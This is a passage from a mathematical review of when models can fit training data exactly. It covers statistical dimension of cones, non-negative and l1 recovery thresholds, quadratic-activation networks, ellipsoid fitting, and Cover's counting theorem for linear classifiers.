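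The analysis of quadratic networks relies on universality even when the inputs are Gaussian. Each sample enters through a matrix of products of its inputs, and these products are not independent because they are all determined by the same d random numbers. Erba and colleagues replace these matrices with ones whose entries are independent Gaussians, relying on earlier theorems which show that the minimum training loss has the same limit. To extend this to the test error, they add a small multiple of a related quantity to the loss. If the minimum losses agree for every such multiple, so do their derivatives with respect to that multiple, which give the quantity itself. Martin and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the equivalence holds throughout training. In their simulations at d = 150, the two versions follow very similar paths, with slight differences that they attribute to the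 finite size.

There is less evidence about minimum-norm interpolators with general penalties. Varma and Hassibi expect their equations to hold for inputs and noise with light tails, but do not prove it. Kur and colleagues leave open whether their sharp jump in prediction error still occurs when the inputs are random signs.

Much weaker assumptions suffice for an upper bound on the error. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, require only that no linear combination of the inputs is too often close to zero relative to its typical size. This allows some heavy-tailed inputs, and the label errors can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who has seen the data. However, the bound is less precise. Even for Gaussian inputs, it allows an excess risk of at least 24 times the average squared label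 error. In their examples, which use Gaussian inputs, d must also exceed n by a logarithmic factor, so the bound does not describe what happens near the threshold.

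## When does an exact fit exist, when is it unique, and when is it correct?

In unconstrained linear regression, exact fits to noisy labels stop existing at n = d, and exact fits to noiseless labels become unique at the same point. If the coefficients must satisfy a constraint, such as being non-negative, these two changes happen at different sample sizes. The minimum-norm fit can become correct at a third, smaller sample size. All three changes depend on whether a randomly oriented flat set intersects a cone.

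### The size of a cone

A cone is a set of vectors that contains every positive multiple of its members. The vectors with no negative entries, for example, form a cone called the non-negative orthant. To measure the size of a closed convex cone C, draw a vector g of d independent standard Gaussian entries and project it onto C, meaning replace it with the nearest point of C. The statistical dimension of C is the average squared length of the result:

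D(C) = E‖projection of g onto C‖²

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, show that this number extends the ordinary notion of dimension from subspaces to cones. Some cases follow directly from the definition:

- Projecting onto a k-dimensional subspace keeps k independent Gaussian components, so D = k.
- Projecting onto a half-line keeps the single component when it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, so D = 1/2.
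- The non-negative orthant is a half-line in each of d coordinates. Statistical dimensions add over separate coordinates, so D = d/2.
- A half-space has d − 1 unrestricted directions and one half-line, so D = d − 1/2.

Other cones are much smaller. For example, vectors whose entries never decrease from first to last form a cone with D = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which is about 7.5 for d = 1,000.

### When a random flat set meets a cone

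Two subspaces in general position share a line only if their dimensions add up to more than d. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that a cone C behaves almost like a subspace of dimension D(C). If X is Gaussian and n < d, its null space is a uniformly random subspace of dimension d − n. This subspace almost certainly contains a ray of the cone when n is well below D(C), and almost certainly meets the cone only at the origin when n is well above D(C). The change spans roughly √D(C) or √(d − D(C)) samples, whichever is smaller, so its width becomes small relative to d in high dimensions.

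The exact fits to labels y form a shifted copy of the null space, which contains the origin only if y is zero. For any fixed non-zero y, this set meets the cone when n is below D(C) but not when n is above it, again with a narrow transition. Amelunxen and colleagues checked this with three cones in 396 dimensions, solving 50 random problems at each sample size. The predicted transitions were at 66.7, 51.0 and 35.5 samples, and the simulated ones were at 66.9, 51.7 and 36.1.

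### Which cone answers which question

Suppose the coefficients must lie in a cone K and the labels are pure noise (β⋆ = 0). An exact fit exists if the flat set of interpolators meets K, so exact fits disappear at n = D(K).

With noiseless labels, β⋆ is always an exact fit. Another exists if adding some non-zero null vector to β⋆ gives an allowed point. The tangent cone at β⋆ contains the directions in which β⋆ can move a short distance without violating the constraint, together with their limits. When the number of samples exceeds this cone's statistical dimension, β⋆ is the only allowed exact fit.

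The descent cone contains the directions in which a short enough move from β⋆ does not increase the norm. For a convex norm, β⋆ is the unique minimum-norm interpolator exactly when the null space contains no descent direction except zero. The recovery threshold is therefore the statistical dimension of the descent cone. If there is also a constraint, only descent directions in the constraint's tangent cone count.

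Adding a member of K to β⋆ gives another member of K, so the tangent cone contains K. Uniqueness with noiseless labels therefore requires at least as many samples as ruling out an exact fit to pure noise.

### Non-negative regression

Suppose that 100 of d = 1,000 true coefficients are positive, the rest are zero, and every fitted coefficient must be non-negative. When the labels are pure noise, the relevant cone is the non-negative orthant, which has statistical dimension d/2, so the threshold is 500. When the labels are noiseless, a positive coefficient can move in either direction but a zero coefficient can only rise. The tangent cone therefore has statistical dimension 100 + 900/2 = 550, which is the threshold in this case. For k positive coefficients, it is (d + k)/2. Without the constraint, both thresholds would be 1,000.

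In this problem, the chance that pure noise has a non-negative exact fit equals the chance of at least n heads in d tosses of a fair coin. With d = 1,000, it is 97% at n = 470, 51% at n = 500 and 3% at n = 530. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) derives the corresponding result for noiseless labels, where the chance that β⋆ is the only non-negative exact fit equals the chance of at least d − n heads in d − k − 1 tosses. In the example, this chance rises from 2% at n = 520 to 50% at n = 550 and 98% at n = 580.

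The proof writes each null vector as a combination of d − n basis vectors, with weights c. Each coordinate of the null vector is then the inner product of c with a random vector of length d − n. A second non-negative fit exists only if some non-zero c has a non-negative inner product with all 900 random vectors that belong to the zero coefficients, which means that those vectors all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. A classical theorem by Wendel gives the probability of this for any distribution that stays the same when any of the vectors is replaced by its negative, provided the vectors are in general position. The result therefore covers many non-Gaussian inputs, including independent inputs drawn from any continuous distribution symmetric about zero.

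Above this threshold, the choice of norm no longer affects the solution. With 600 noiseless samples and 1,000 coefficients, any method that returns a non-negative exact fit almost certainly returns β⋆.

### Why noise moves the threshold

When the labels contain both signal and noise, the largest sample size with an exact fit lies between 500 and 550. The same geometry gives this size if the noise is Gaussian and enters as an extra column of X.

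Write the noise as σg, where g has standard Gaussian entries. A fit β⋆ + v is exact if Xv = σg. Equivalently, the pair (v, w) with w = σ satisfies

Xv − wg = 0

This equation says that (v, w) lies in the null space of a Gaussian matrix with d + 1 columns. Multiplying the pair by a positive number preserves the equation, and the requirement that β⋆ + v be non-negative becomes

vⱼ ≥ −(w/σ)β⋆ⱼ for every j, with w > 0

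These conditions define a cone in d + 1 dimensions, and its statistical dimension is the threshold for noisy labels. The cone depends on the noise level σ because σ determines how far each positive coefficient can fall before it reaches zero, relative to the noise being fitted. When σ is very large, this relative distance is negligible and the cone is nearly the orthant with one extra half-line. As σ shrinks, the relative distance grows and the statistical dimension approaches that of the tangent cone.

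In unconstrained regression, vⱼ has no lower limit, so the conditions don't depend on σ and the threshold is d at every noise level. More generally, noise can move the threshold when the allowed set looks different at different distances from β⋆, as an orthant does but a subspace does not.

If the k positive coefficients all have the same size b, the threshold for large d is given by two equations:

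n = (d − k)/2 + kΦ(x)

σ²/‖β⋆‖² = φ(x)/x − Φ(−x)

Here Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and x is b divided by the standard deviation of the effective noise in each coefficient. Non-negative least squares behaves like a shrinkage rule that keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. A coefficient is therefore positive in the fit with probability 1/2 if its true value is zero, and with probability Φ(x) if its true value is b. The first equation sets the expected number of positive coefficients at the threshold equal to n, which is the earlier condition that an interpolator has n degrees of freedom.

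The table solves these equations for d = 1,000 and ‖β⋆‖² = 1.

| Noise variance σ² | Threshold, 100 positive coefficients | Threshold, all 1,000 positive | Threshold without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 504 | 535 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 511 | 609 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 524 | 738 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 546 | 958 | 1,000 |
| → 0 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Han (2022), in *Noisy linear inverse problems under convex constraints*, analyses the error of constrained least squares for any finite-variance noise. For non-negative regression, Han's condition for the training error to vanish gives the same two equations. Erba and colleagues find that the threshold also depends on the noise in quadratic networks, which have a different constraint cone.

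The constraint also limits the test error. With 100 positive coefficients and σ² = 0.25, the excess risk of non-negative least squares rises to about 12.7 as n falls towards 524. Ordinary least squares has an infinite limiting risk at its own threshold, n = 1,000. Han also bounds the constrained risk on both sides when n exceeds the statistical dimension of the tangent cone T:

σ² D(K)/(n − D(K)) ≤ excess risk ≤ σ² D(T)/(n − D(T))

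For a subspace, the two bounds are equal, and for the whole space they give the ridgeless formula σ²d/(n − d). In the example, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.31 at n = 1,000, the sample size at which the unconstrained fit is worst. The upper bound becomes exact as the noise vanishes.

The tangent cone can be much larger than the constraint cone. Suppose the coefficients must never decrease from first to last. With d = 1,000, such coefficients can fit pure noise exactly only up to about seven samples. But if the true coefficients β⋆ strictly increase, they can move slightly in any direction without breaking the constraint. The tangent cone is therefore the whole space, and noiseless labels do not have a unique fit until n = 1,000.

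Accurate prediction does not require as many samples as uniqueness. Han proves that, with noisy labels and a moderate total rise in the coefficients, the excess risk of constrained least squares tends to zero once n is much larger than log d. The two requirements can differ because uniqueness fails even if all the other exact fits are very close to β⋆.

### When the minimum ℓ1 norm recovers the signal

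The next case has no sign constraint, and a fraction ρ of the true coefficients are non-zero. A direction v is in the ℓ1 descent cone if moving along v shrinks the non-zero coefficients enough to reduce the norm by at least as much as changing the other coefficients increases it.

The statistical dimension D(C) is easier to calculate from the polar cone of C, which contains every vector at an angle of at least 90° to all members of C. D(C) is the average squared distance from g to this polar cone. For the ℓ1 descent cone, each vector in the polar cone has a scale t ≥ 0. Its entries equal t times the sign of the corresponding entry of β⋆ where that entry is non-zero, and can take any value from −t to t elsewhere.

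For fixed t, the squared distance from g averages 1 + t² for each non-zero coefficient. For each zero coefficient it averages E(|G| − t)₊², where G is a standard Gaussian variable and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. Choosing the best t gives the recovery threshold:

n/d = minimum over t ≥ 0 of ρ(1 + t²) + (1 − ρ)E(|G| − t)₊²

For ρ = 0.1, the expression has a minimum of 0.329, at t ≈ 1.14. With d = 1,000, minimising the ℓ1 norm therefore recovers all 100 non-zero coefficients from about 329 noiseless samples, although the exact fit is not unique until n = 1,000.

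The formula is an approximation because it uses one t for all draws of g instead of the best t for each. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the statistical dimension by at most 2√(d/k) for k non-zero coefficients, or about six samples here. In their simulations with d = 100, the sample size at which recovery succeeded half the time followed the predicted curve very closely. Donoho and Tanner had already derived an equivalent formula for the sufficient sample size from their study of random polytopes.

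At the minimising t, the formula simplifies to

n/d = ρ + (1 − ρ)P(|G| > t)

so n again counts degrees of freedom. The 100 non-zero coefficients use one each, and about a quarter of the other 900 use one each, because their effective noise exceeds the soft-thresholding cutoff. This is the limit of the earlier equations for ℓ1 interpolation as the effective noise level τ goes to zero. At this sample ratio, the earlier finding of Kur and colleagues that prediction error changes much faster than training error near interpolation takes its most extreme form. If few of the non-zero coefficients are close to zero, both errors vanish as λ falls to its critical value, but the training error vanishes infinitely faster.

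### Why the ℓ2 norm does not recover before n = d

The squared ℓ2 norm is smooth, so its descent directions at a non-zero β⋆ form an open half-space, which has statistical dimension d − 1/2. This agrees with the earlier formula for the missed signal, which shows that the ℓ2 fit at n = 329 still misses about 67% of the squared length of β⋆ on average.

No other ℓr norm with 1 < r < ∞ recovers β⋆ when n < d, because these norms are smooth away from the origin. An r close to 1 may still give a small error for sparse coefficients. Chinot and colleagues similarly note that, without noise, their error bounds give exact recovery only when the norm has a sharp enough corner at the true signal.

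A corner of the norm ball helps recovery only if the true coefficient vector lies at it. The ℓ∞ norm has corners where several coefficients share the largest absolute value. Amelunxen and colleagues show that when s coefficients share it, the norm's descent cone at that point has statistical dimension d − s/2. The table compares recovery thresholds for d = 1,000.

| True coefficients | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
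|---|---|---|---|
| 50 non-zero, equal in absolute value | 204 | 1,000 | 975 |
| 100 non-zero, equal in absolute value | 329 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 500 non-zero, equal in absolute value | 831 | 1,000 | 750 |
| All non-zero, equal in absolute value | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Independent Gaussian values | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ℓ1 thresholds depend only on the number of non-zero coefficients, not their sizes, because the descent cone is the same for a large coefficient as for a small one of the same sign. With noisy labels, sizes matter again and no recovery threshold exists, because an interpolator must also fit the noise. In the earlier example with 50 non-zero coefficients, 500 samples and σ² = 0.25, the ℓ1 interpolator had an excess risk of 0.51. Without noise, its excess risk would be zero with about 204 samples or more. Kur and Pathak likewise describe the ℓ1 interpolator as accurate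 without noise but highly sensitive to it.

### Constraints and norms together

If the analyst knows that the coefficients are non-negative and also minimises their ℓ1 norm, recovery needs even fewer samples. A zero coefficient can then only increase, so G replaces |G| in the recovery formula. For 100 positive coefficients out of 1,000, the formula's minimum falls from 0.329 to 0.265. Between about 265 and 550 samples, the minimum-norm fit is correct even though other non-negative exact fits exist. Martin and colleagues find that quadratic networks also have a recovery threshold below the uniqueness threshold when labels are noiseless and the target network has fewer hidden units than inputs.

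Donoho and Tanner show that a single unusual sample can remove this gap. If one row of X is all ones, its label is the sum of the coefficients, which for non-negative coefficients is their ℓ1 norm. All non-negative exact fits then have the same norm, so if β⋆ is the unique minimum-norm fit, it is also the only non-negative one. The uniqueness threshold drops from 550 to about 265. The formula (d + k)/2 may therefore give far too high a threshold for the many real data sets whose inputs have a non-zero mean.

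Correlation between inputs can shift the threshold just as much. If the covariance matrix is invertible, the threshold of unconstrained regression stays at n = d, but correlation can change the angles of a cone and therefore its statistical dimension. Suppose that each of the 1,000 inputs is the sum of a shared Gaussian component and an independent one of equal variance, so that every pair has correlation 0.5. Each column of X then lies at roughly 45° to the vector of shared components. Non-negative combinations of the columns also stay well within 90° of that vector, while pure noise is nearly perpendicular to it. A non-negative exact fit to pure noise is therefore very unlikely even with 50 samples, whereas the threshold for uncorrelated inputs is 500.

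## Where does the threshold lie for networks with quadratic activations?

A two-layer network with at least d hidden units, each of which squares its input, can fit noisy labels exactly up to a sample size between d²/4 and d²/2. Where the threshold falls in that range depends on the noise and on the function that generated the labels. Training such a network amounts to linear regression in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The geometry of non-negative regression therefore applies, with eigenvalues in place of coefficients.

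### From a network to a matrix

Suppose the network has m hidden units, each with a weight vector wⱼ of length d. In the version that Erba and colleagues study, the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ [(wⱼᵀx)² − ‖wⱼ‖²]/d

Subtracting ‖wⱼ‖² makes the activation average to zero over standard Gaussian inputs. The labels are the output of a teacher network of the same form with m⋆ hidden units, plus noise of variance σ². The network being trained is the student.

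Each square expands into products of two weights and two inputs. After summing over the hidden units, the weights affect the prediction only through the d × d matrix

S = (1/√(md)) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

and the prediction becomes

f(x) = Tr(AS), where A = (xxᵀ − I)/√d

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Tr(AS) is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and S. The prediction is therefore linear in S, although quadratic in the weights. For example, with d = 2, let S have diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b. The prediction for the input (1, 2) is then (4b + 3c)/√2, so each label gives one linear equation in a, b and c.

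Weight decay, the squared ℓ2 penalty on the weights, also becomes linear in S:

Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² = √(md) Tr(S)

S is a sum of terms wⱼwⱼᵀ, so it is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues). Its trace therefore equals its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm favours matrices with few non-zero eigenvalues, just as penalising the ℓ1 norm favours vectors with few non-zero coefficients. Narrow networks can represent such matrices. As λ → 0+, the student converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

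If m ≥ d, every positive semidefinite matrix S corresponds to some set of weights, and the problem in S is convex. If the student is narrower, S must also have rank at most m, and this constraint is not convex.

The sample size has to grow like d² because S has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Ridge regression on the same products of inputs, but without the eigenvalue constraint, has its threshold at d(d + 1)/2 samples for every teacher.

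### Two cones, two limits

When the labels are pure noise, exact fits should disappear once n reaches the statistical dimension of the whole cone of positive semidefinite matrices. This dimension is the average squared length of a random symmetric Gaussian matrix after projection onto the cone, which keeps the positive eigenvalues and sets the negative ones to zero. Before projection, the average squared length is d(d + 1)/2. The matrix and its negative have the same distribution, so the positive eigenvalues account for half of this average. The statistical dimension is therefore d(d + 1)/4, and the threshold is n/d² = 1/4 for large d.

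With noiseless labels, the relevant cone is the tangent cone at the teacher's matrix S⋆. Let k = m⋆/d be the teacher's relative width, and suppose k < 1, so that S⋆ has kd positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero. A small change to S⋆ is unrestricted within the kd directions the teacher uses and in the entries linking them to the rest. Within the remaining (1 − k)d directions, it must be positive semidefinite, which halves their contribution to the count. The table gives the count for k = 0.2 and d = 100.

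| Part of the matrix | Free entries | Statistical dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Within the teacher's 20 directions | 210 | 210 |
| Between those 20 and the other 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Within the other 80 directions | 3,240 | 1,620 |
| Total | 5,050 | 3,430 |

In the limit of large d, the total divided by d² is

k²/2 + k(1 − k) + (1 − k)²/4 = (1 + 2k − k²)/4

For k = 0.2 the threshold is 0.34, compared with 0.5 from counting parameters. If k ≥ 1 and S⋆ has full rank, a small enough change in any direction is allowed, so the threshold is 1/2.

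Erba and colleagues obtain the same limits, (1 + 2k − k²)/4 or 1/2 as the noise vanishes and 1/4 as it dominates, from their fixed-point equations. At intermediate noise levels the threshold depends on all the teacher's eigenvalues. They state the formula for teachers with random weights and expect it to hold more widely. For a teacher with d equal eigenvalues it reduces to

n/d² = ½ E[s(s + c)₊]

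σ²/(signal variance) = E[(s − c)₊]/c

Here s follows the semicircle distribution between −2 and 2, which is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix. The constant c is the teacher's eigenvalue relative to the effective noise in the fit. The threshold falls from 0.5 without noise to 0.38 when the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, and to 0.31 when the two are equal.

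The theorem behind the fixed-point equations covers only λ > 0 and m ≥ d, so the threshold formula, which sets λ = 0, is heuristic. If the matrices A had independent Gaussian entries, the cone theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues would prove both limits. The missing step is extending that result to the actual matrices A.

Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, give a direct proof for full-rank teachers. They show that every exact fit to noiseless labels predicts perfectly if the matrices xxᵀ of the training inputs x span the space of symmetric matrices. For inputs with a continuous distribution, they almost surely span it once n ≥ d(d + 1)/2. With fewer samples, some exact fit has positive test error. The paper's activations are not centred, but this does not change the leading-order threshold for a full-rank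 teacher.

### Ellipsoid fitting and the value 1/4

The same value appears in an older geometric problem, that of whether n random points in d dimensions all lie on some ellipsoid centred at the origin. Algebraically, this means that some positive semidefinite matrix R satisfies xᵢᵀRxᵢ = 1 for every point xᵢ.

A sphere of radius √d nearly passes through Gaussian points, but their squared distances from the origin vary around d by about √(2d). The ellipsoid has to fit these random deviations, much as a student network has to fit label noise. Numerical experiments from 2011 to 2013 suggested that an ellipsoid can pass through all n points up to n = d²/4.

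Proving it took more than a decade. Successive papers proved that an ellipsoid exists when n is much smaller than d^(3/2), then up to d² divided by a power of log d, and then up to a small constant times d². *Exact threshold for approximate ellipsoid fitting of random points* (Maillard and Bandeira, 2023) located the transition for approximate fits at n/d² = 1/4. Below this threshold, some ellipsoid improves on the sphere's error by any chosen factor. In April 2025, *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, still listed the exact version as unsolved. The best proven upper limit was about d²/2, from counting equations.

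Koehler and Sohn (2026) prove in *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting* that, with probability tending to one, an exact ellipsoid exists if n/d² stays below 1/4 and none exists if it stays above. Their proof covers the matrices xxᵀ themselves, whereas the threshold had previously been proved only for Gaussian substitutes. The result concerns constant labels, so it does not by itself prove the threshold for noisy labels from a teacher.

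Their formula for the smallest possible error also shows why the transition is hard to see in an experiment: the error grows only quadratically with distance above the threshold. At n = 0.26d², 4% past the threshold, the best ellipsoid's mean squared error is still only about 0.1% of the sphere's.

The value is specific to Gaussian inputs, or at least to inputs with the same fourth moment. Koehler and Sohn allow any independent coordinates with mean zero, variance one, a common fourth moment and light tails, and find that the threshold falls as the fourth moment rises. As the fourth moment approaches its minimum of 1, the threshold approaches 1/2. Quadratic networks provide a possible explanation. If every input is 1 or −1, then xⱼ² − 1 is always zero, so the diagonal of S has no effect on a centred prediction. Increasing the diagonal can then remove all the negative eigenvalues without changing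 the fit, so the constraint no longer limits which labels the student can match.

### When the smallest fit recovers the teacher

With noiseless labels, the recovery threshold comes from a smaller cone, which contains only the allowed directions that do not increase the trace. The calculation follows the one for the ℓ1 norm and gives, for k < 1,

n/d² = minimum over t ≥ 0 of k − k²/2 + k(1 − k)t²/2 + ½(1 − k)² E[(s − t)₊²]

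where s again follows the semicircle distribution. The first two terms count the free parameters of a positive semidefinite matrix of rank kd. The last two are the price of not knowing which kd directions the teacher uses. For k = 0.2 the minimum is about 0.256, at t ≈ 0.66. Erba and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from their equations and note that it agrees with earlier work on recovering low-rank matrices.

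| Teacher width k | Parameters of S⋆, divided by d² | Recovery threshold | Uniqueness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.327 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| 1 or more | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The gap between the last two columns is largest for narrow teachers. At k = 0.01, the minimum-norm fit is correct with less than a tenth of the samples needed for the fit to be unique.

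As k goes to zero, the best t approaches 2, the edge of the semicircle, and the last term becomes negligible. What remains is k + 2k, so recovery needs

n = 3m⋆d

samples, three for every weight in the teacher. The formula approaches this limit slowly. It gives 2.3m⋆d at k = 0.01 and only 1.3m⋆d at k = 0.2, so the narrow-teacher rule would greatly overstate the requirement for a moderately wide teacher.

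Erba and colleagues also give the test error on the way to recovery. Let a = n/(m⋆d). Relative to always predicting zero, the error of a narrow teacher's smallest exact fit is

- 1 for a ≤ 1/2
- (2/9)a(4 − √(6a − 2))² for a between 1/2 and 3
- 0 for a ≥ 3

The student therefore learns nothing useful from the first m⋆d/2 samples. The relative error is still 0.89 at a = 1 but falls to 0.31 at a = 2.

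### Simulations and the error cusp

Erba and colleagues tested their theory with k = 0.2. For noiseless labels, they trained the network itself by gradient descent at d = 300, with 16 random draws of the teacher and training data. The test errors closely followed the predicted curve, even where they were very small.

The experiments with noisy labels used σ² = 0.5, about a fifth of the signal variance, and λ = 0.02. The network was trained at d = 300 with L-BFGS, a faster optimiser than gradient descent, and the convex matrix problem was solved separately at d = 50 and d = 100. Both methods gave errors close to the same curve. This is good evidence for the mapping from weights to matrices, and for the claim that a network with m ≥ d has no local minima that could trap training. It is weaker evidence about the threshold, because a fixed positive penalty smooths the behaviour there.

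In their theoretical curves, the test error for σ² = 0.5 develops a cusp, a sharp peak, as λ falls towards zero. This double descent peak occurs at the sample ratio where the limiting training loss first becomes positive. As in non-negative regression, its height is finite in the high-dimensional limit, because the fit cannot have negative eigenvalues and so cannot use arbitrarily large cancelling terms to match the noise. For the teacher with equal eigenvalues and noise variance equal to a quarter of the signal variance, the equations give an excess risk at the cusp of about 1.5 times that of predicting zero.

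Martin and colleagues also find the peak in simulations of gradient descent, and a larger penalty lowers it. No peak appears at their smallest noise levels. They suggest that whether a peak appears depends on how λ compares with the noise, so a smooth curve at one small λ does not rule out a cusp in the limit.

### The effect of student width

The results so far are for students with at least d hidden units. Martin and colleagues extend the thresholds to narrower students that are at least as wide as the teacher. In their analysis, such a student keeps only the m largest positive eigenvalues of the noisy, shrunken version of S⋆ that a wide student learns, so width matters only if that matrix has more than m positive eigenvalues.

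Just above the uniqueness threshold for noiseless labels, the effective noise is so small that it leaves the teacher's kd eigenvalues positive and splits the other (1 − k)d evenly between positive and negative values. The unrestricted fit therefore has rank (1 + k)d/2 here, and any student at least that wide can represent it. At the recovery threshold, the penalty also removes the smaller positive eigenvalues, so the rank is lower. The table applies the formulas to k = 0.3.

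| Student width m | Recovery threshold | Interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3d (matches the teacher) | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 0.4d | 0.318 | 0.338 |
| 0.54d | 0.327 | 0.374 |
| 0.65d | 0.327 | 0.3775 |
| d or more | 0.327 | 0.3775 |

The interpolation threshold rises from 0.255 at matched width to 0.3775 at m = 0.65d and then stays constant. The number of samples needed to recover the teacher stops rising earlier, at about m = 0.54d. A student of any greater width needs about 28% more samples for recovery than one of matched width.

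The two thresholds coincide only when the student matches the teacher's width or when both networks have at least d hidden units. In the first case, the rank limit leaves no alternative solutions for the penalty to exclude. In the second, the teacher has full rank, so there is no low-rank structure for the penalty to use.

The values for narrow students have not been proved, and the evidence for them is numerical. For example, with k = 0.2 and m = 0.3d, gradient descent at several positive penalties gave test errors and training losses close to the predictions.

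### The conflict with an earlier threshold of 2d

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, seem to contradict the value 1/4 for narrow teachers. They consider a teacher with one hidden unit, a student with at least d hidden units, and noiseless labels. They prove that, as d grows, exact fits other than the teacher almost certainly exist if n ≤ 2d, whereas if n > 2d there is a non-vanishing probability that the teacher is the only exact fit. For d = 100, this puts the transition at 200 samples, compared with about 2,500 from the formula (1 + 2k − k²)/4.

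Martin and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that teachers with a fixed number of hidden units belong to a different regime. The networks also differ in a simpler way, because Sarao Mannelli and colleagues do not centre the activations. Their prediction is proportional to xᵀSx, without the subtracted trace.

We can test whether this matters by adding a non-zero positive semidefinite matrix R to S⋆ and checking whether the fit stays exact. Without centring, the prediction for training input xᵢ rises in proportion to xᵢᵀRxᵢ, which is never negative. Once the inputs span all d dimensions, xᵢᵀRxᵢ is positive for at least one of them, so no such R can produce a second exact fit.

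With centring, the change is proportional to xᵢᵀRxᵢ − Tr(R). This is zero for every sample if R, rescaled to have trace 1, defines an ellipsoid through all the training inputs. Such ellipsoids should exist up to about n = d²/4, since fixing the trace adds only one equation to the n given by the samples. Every centred network would then have infinitely many exact fits below d²/4, however simple its teacher. Centring is therefore why one threshold grows like d and the other like d².

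Centring also matters for wider teachers. Without it, the average label nearly fixes the trace of S, because the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is close to the identity matrix when n is much larger than d. All exact fits then have almost the same nuclear norm, just as a row of ones gave all non-negative fits the same ℓ1 norm in Donoho and Tanner's example. The exact fit should therefore become unique at the recovery threshold. For k = 0.2, the point of uniqueness would move from 0.34 to about 0.256. This argument is heuristic, but it gives the right order for narrow teachers, a multiple of m⋆d. The factor of 3 need not apply to a single hidden unit, since its derivation lets m⋆ grow with d.

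Centring does not rescue everything in the earlier paper. By counting constraints, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also propose a threshold for wider teachers,

n = d(m⋆ + 1) − m⋆(m⋆ + 1)/2

which becomes k − k²/2 when divided by d². Erba and colleagues reject this formula for teachers whose width is proportional to d, because for small k it falls below the 1/4 needed to rule out fits to random labels. That objection compares centred with uncentred networks. But the formula also looks too low for uncentred ones: at k = 0.2 it gives 0.18, well short of 0.256. It equals the parameter count of S⋆, which is the threshold that Martin and colleagues find for a student of matched width, not for a wide one.

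The simulations supporting the formula used gradient descent with d = 4, 8 and 16. For three teacher units and d = 16, the formula gives 58 samples and the recovery calculation about 63, too close to distinguish with networks of this size. Gradient descent might also find the teacher even when other exact fits exist, so its success does not show that the fit is unique.

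## Where does the threshold lie in classification and in general neural networks?

In classification, the threshold depends on what counts as a fit. A linear model with d coefficients can match random labels of 1 and −1 exactly only up to n = d samples, but it can usually put every sample on the correct side of a plane up to about n = 2d. For neural networks in general, no formula for the threshold is known. Measured values depend on the labels and training procedure as well as the number of parameters.

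### Exact values and correct sides

Suppose each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of xᵢᵀβ. The squared loss is zero only if xᵢᵀβ = yᵢ for every sample, which gives n equations in d unknowns. With continuous inputs, the threshold for random labels is therefore still n = d, even though the labels take only two values. Correct classification requires only that

yᵢxᵢᵀβ > 0 for every i

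The data are linearly separable if some β satisfies these inequalities. For one sample with input (1, 2) and label 1, the exact fits form the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, but the correct classifiers fill the half-plane b₁ + 2b₂ > 0.

Small changes to a correct classifier leave it correct, so a correct classifier is never unique. Therefore, only the definition of the threshold based on whether a correct classifier exists carries over to classification.

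### Cover's count

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n inputs in d dimensions a plane through the origin can separate. The inputs may lie anywhere, provided that every d of them are linearly independent.

Let M(n, d) be this number. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one input at a time. If some separating plane for the old inputs passes through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new input on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring the plane to pass through the new input removes one degree of freedom, so M(n, d − 1) labelings extend in two ways and

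M(n + 1, d) = M(n, d) + M(n, d − 1)

A single input has two labelings, both separable. Repeating the step gives

M(n, d) = 2 Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C is the binomial coefficient. With d = 2, a line can separate 6 of the 8 labelings of three inputs, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 1,000, this probability is 99% at n = 1,900, exactly 50% at n = 2,000 and about 1% at n = 2,100. For Gaussian inputs, the geometry of cones gives the same threshold. The possible prediction vectors form a random d-dimensional subspace, and the vectors with the correct signs form an orthant of statistical dimension n/2. The two typically meet when d + n/2 > n, that is, when n < 2d.

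The count also applies to a linear classifier on p fixed features of the inputs, so its threshold is 2p samples. For example, ten raw inputs have 66 quadratic features, and a linear classifier on those features can fit about 132 random labels. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, finds the same maximum of two samples per first-layer weight for networks whose first hidden layer consists of threshold units. Since a random binary label carries one bit, this is a capacity of two bits per weight.

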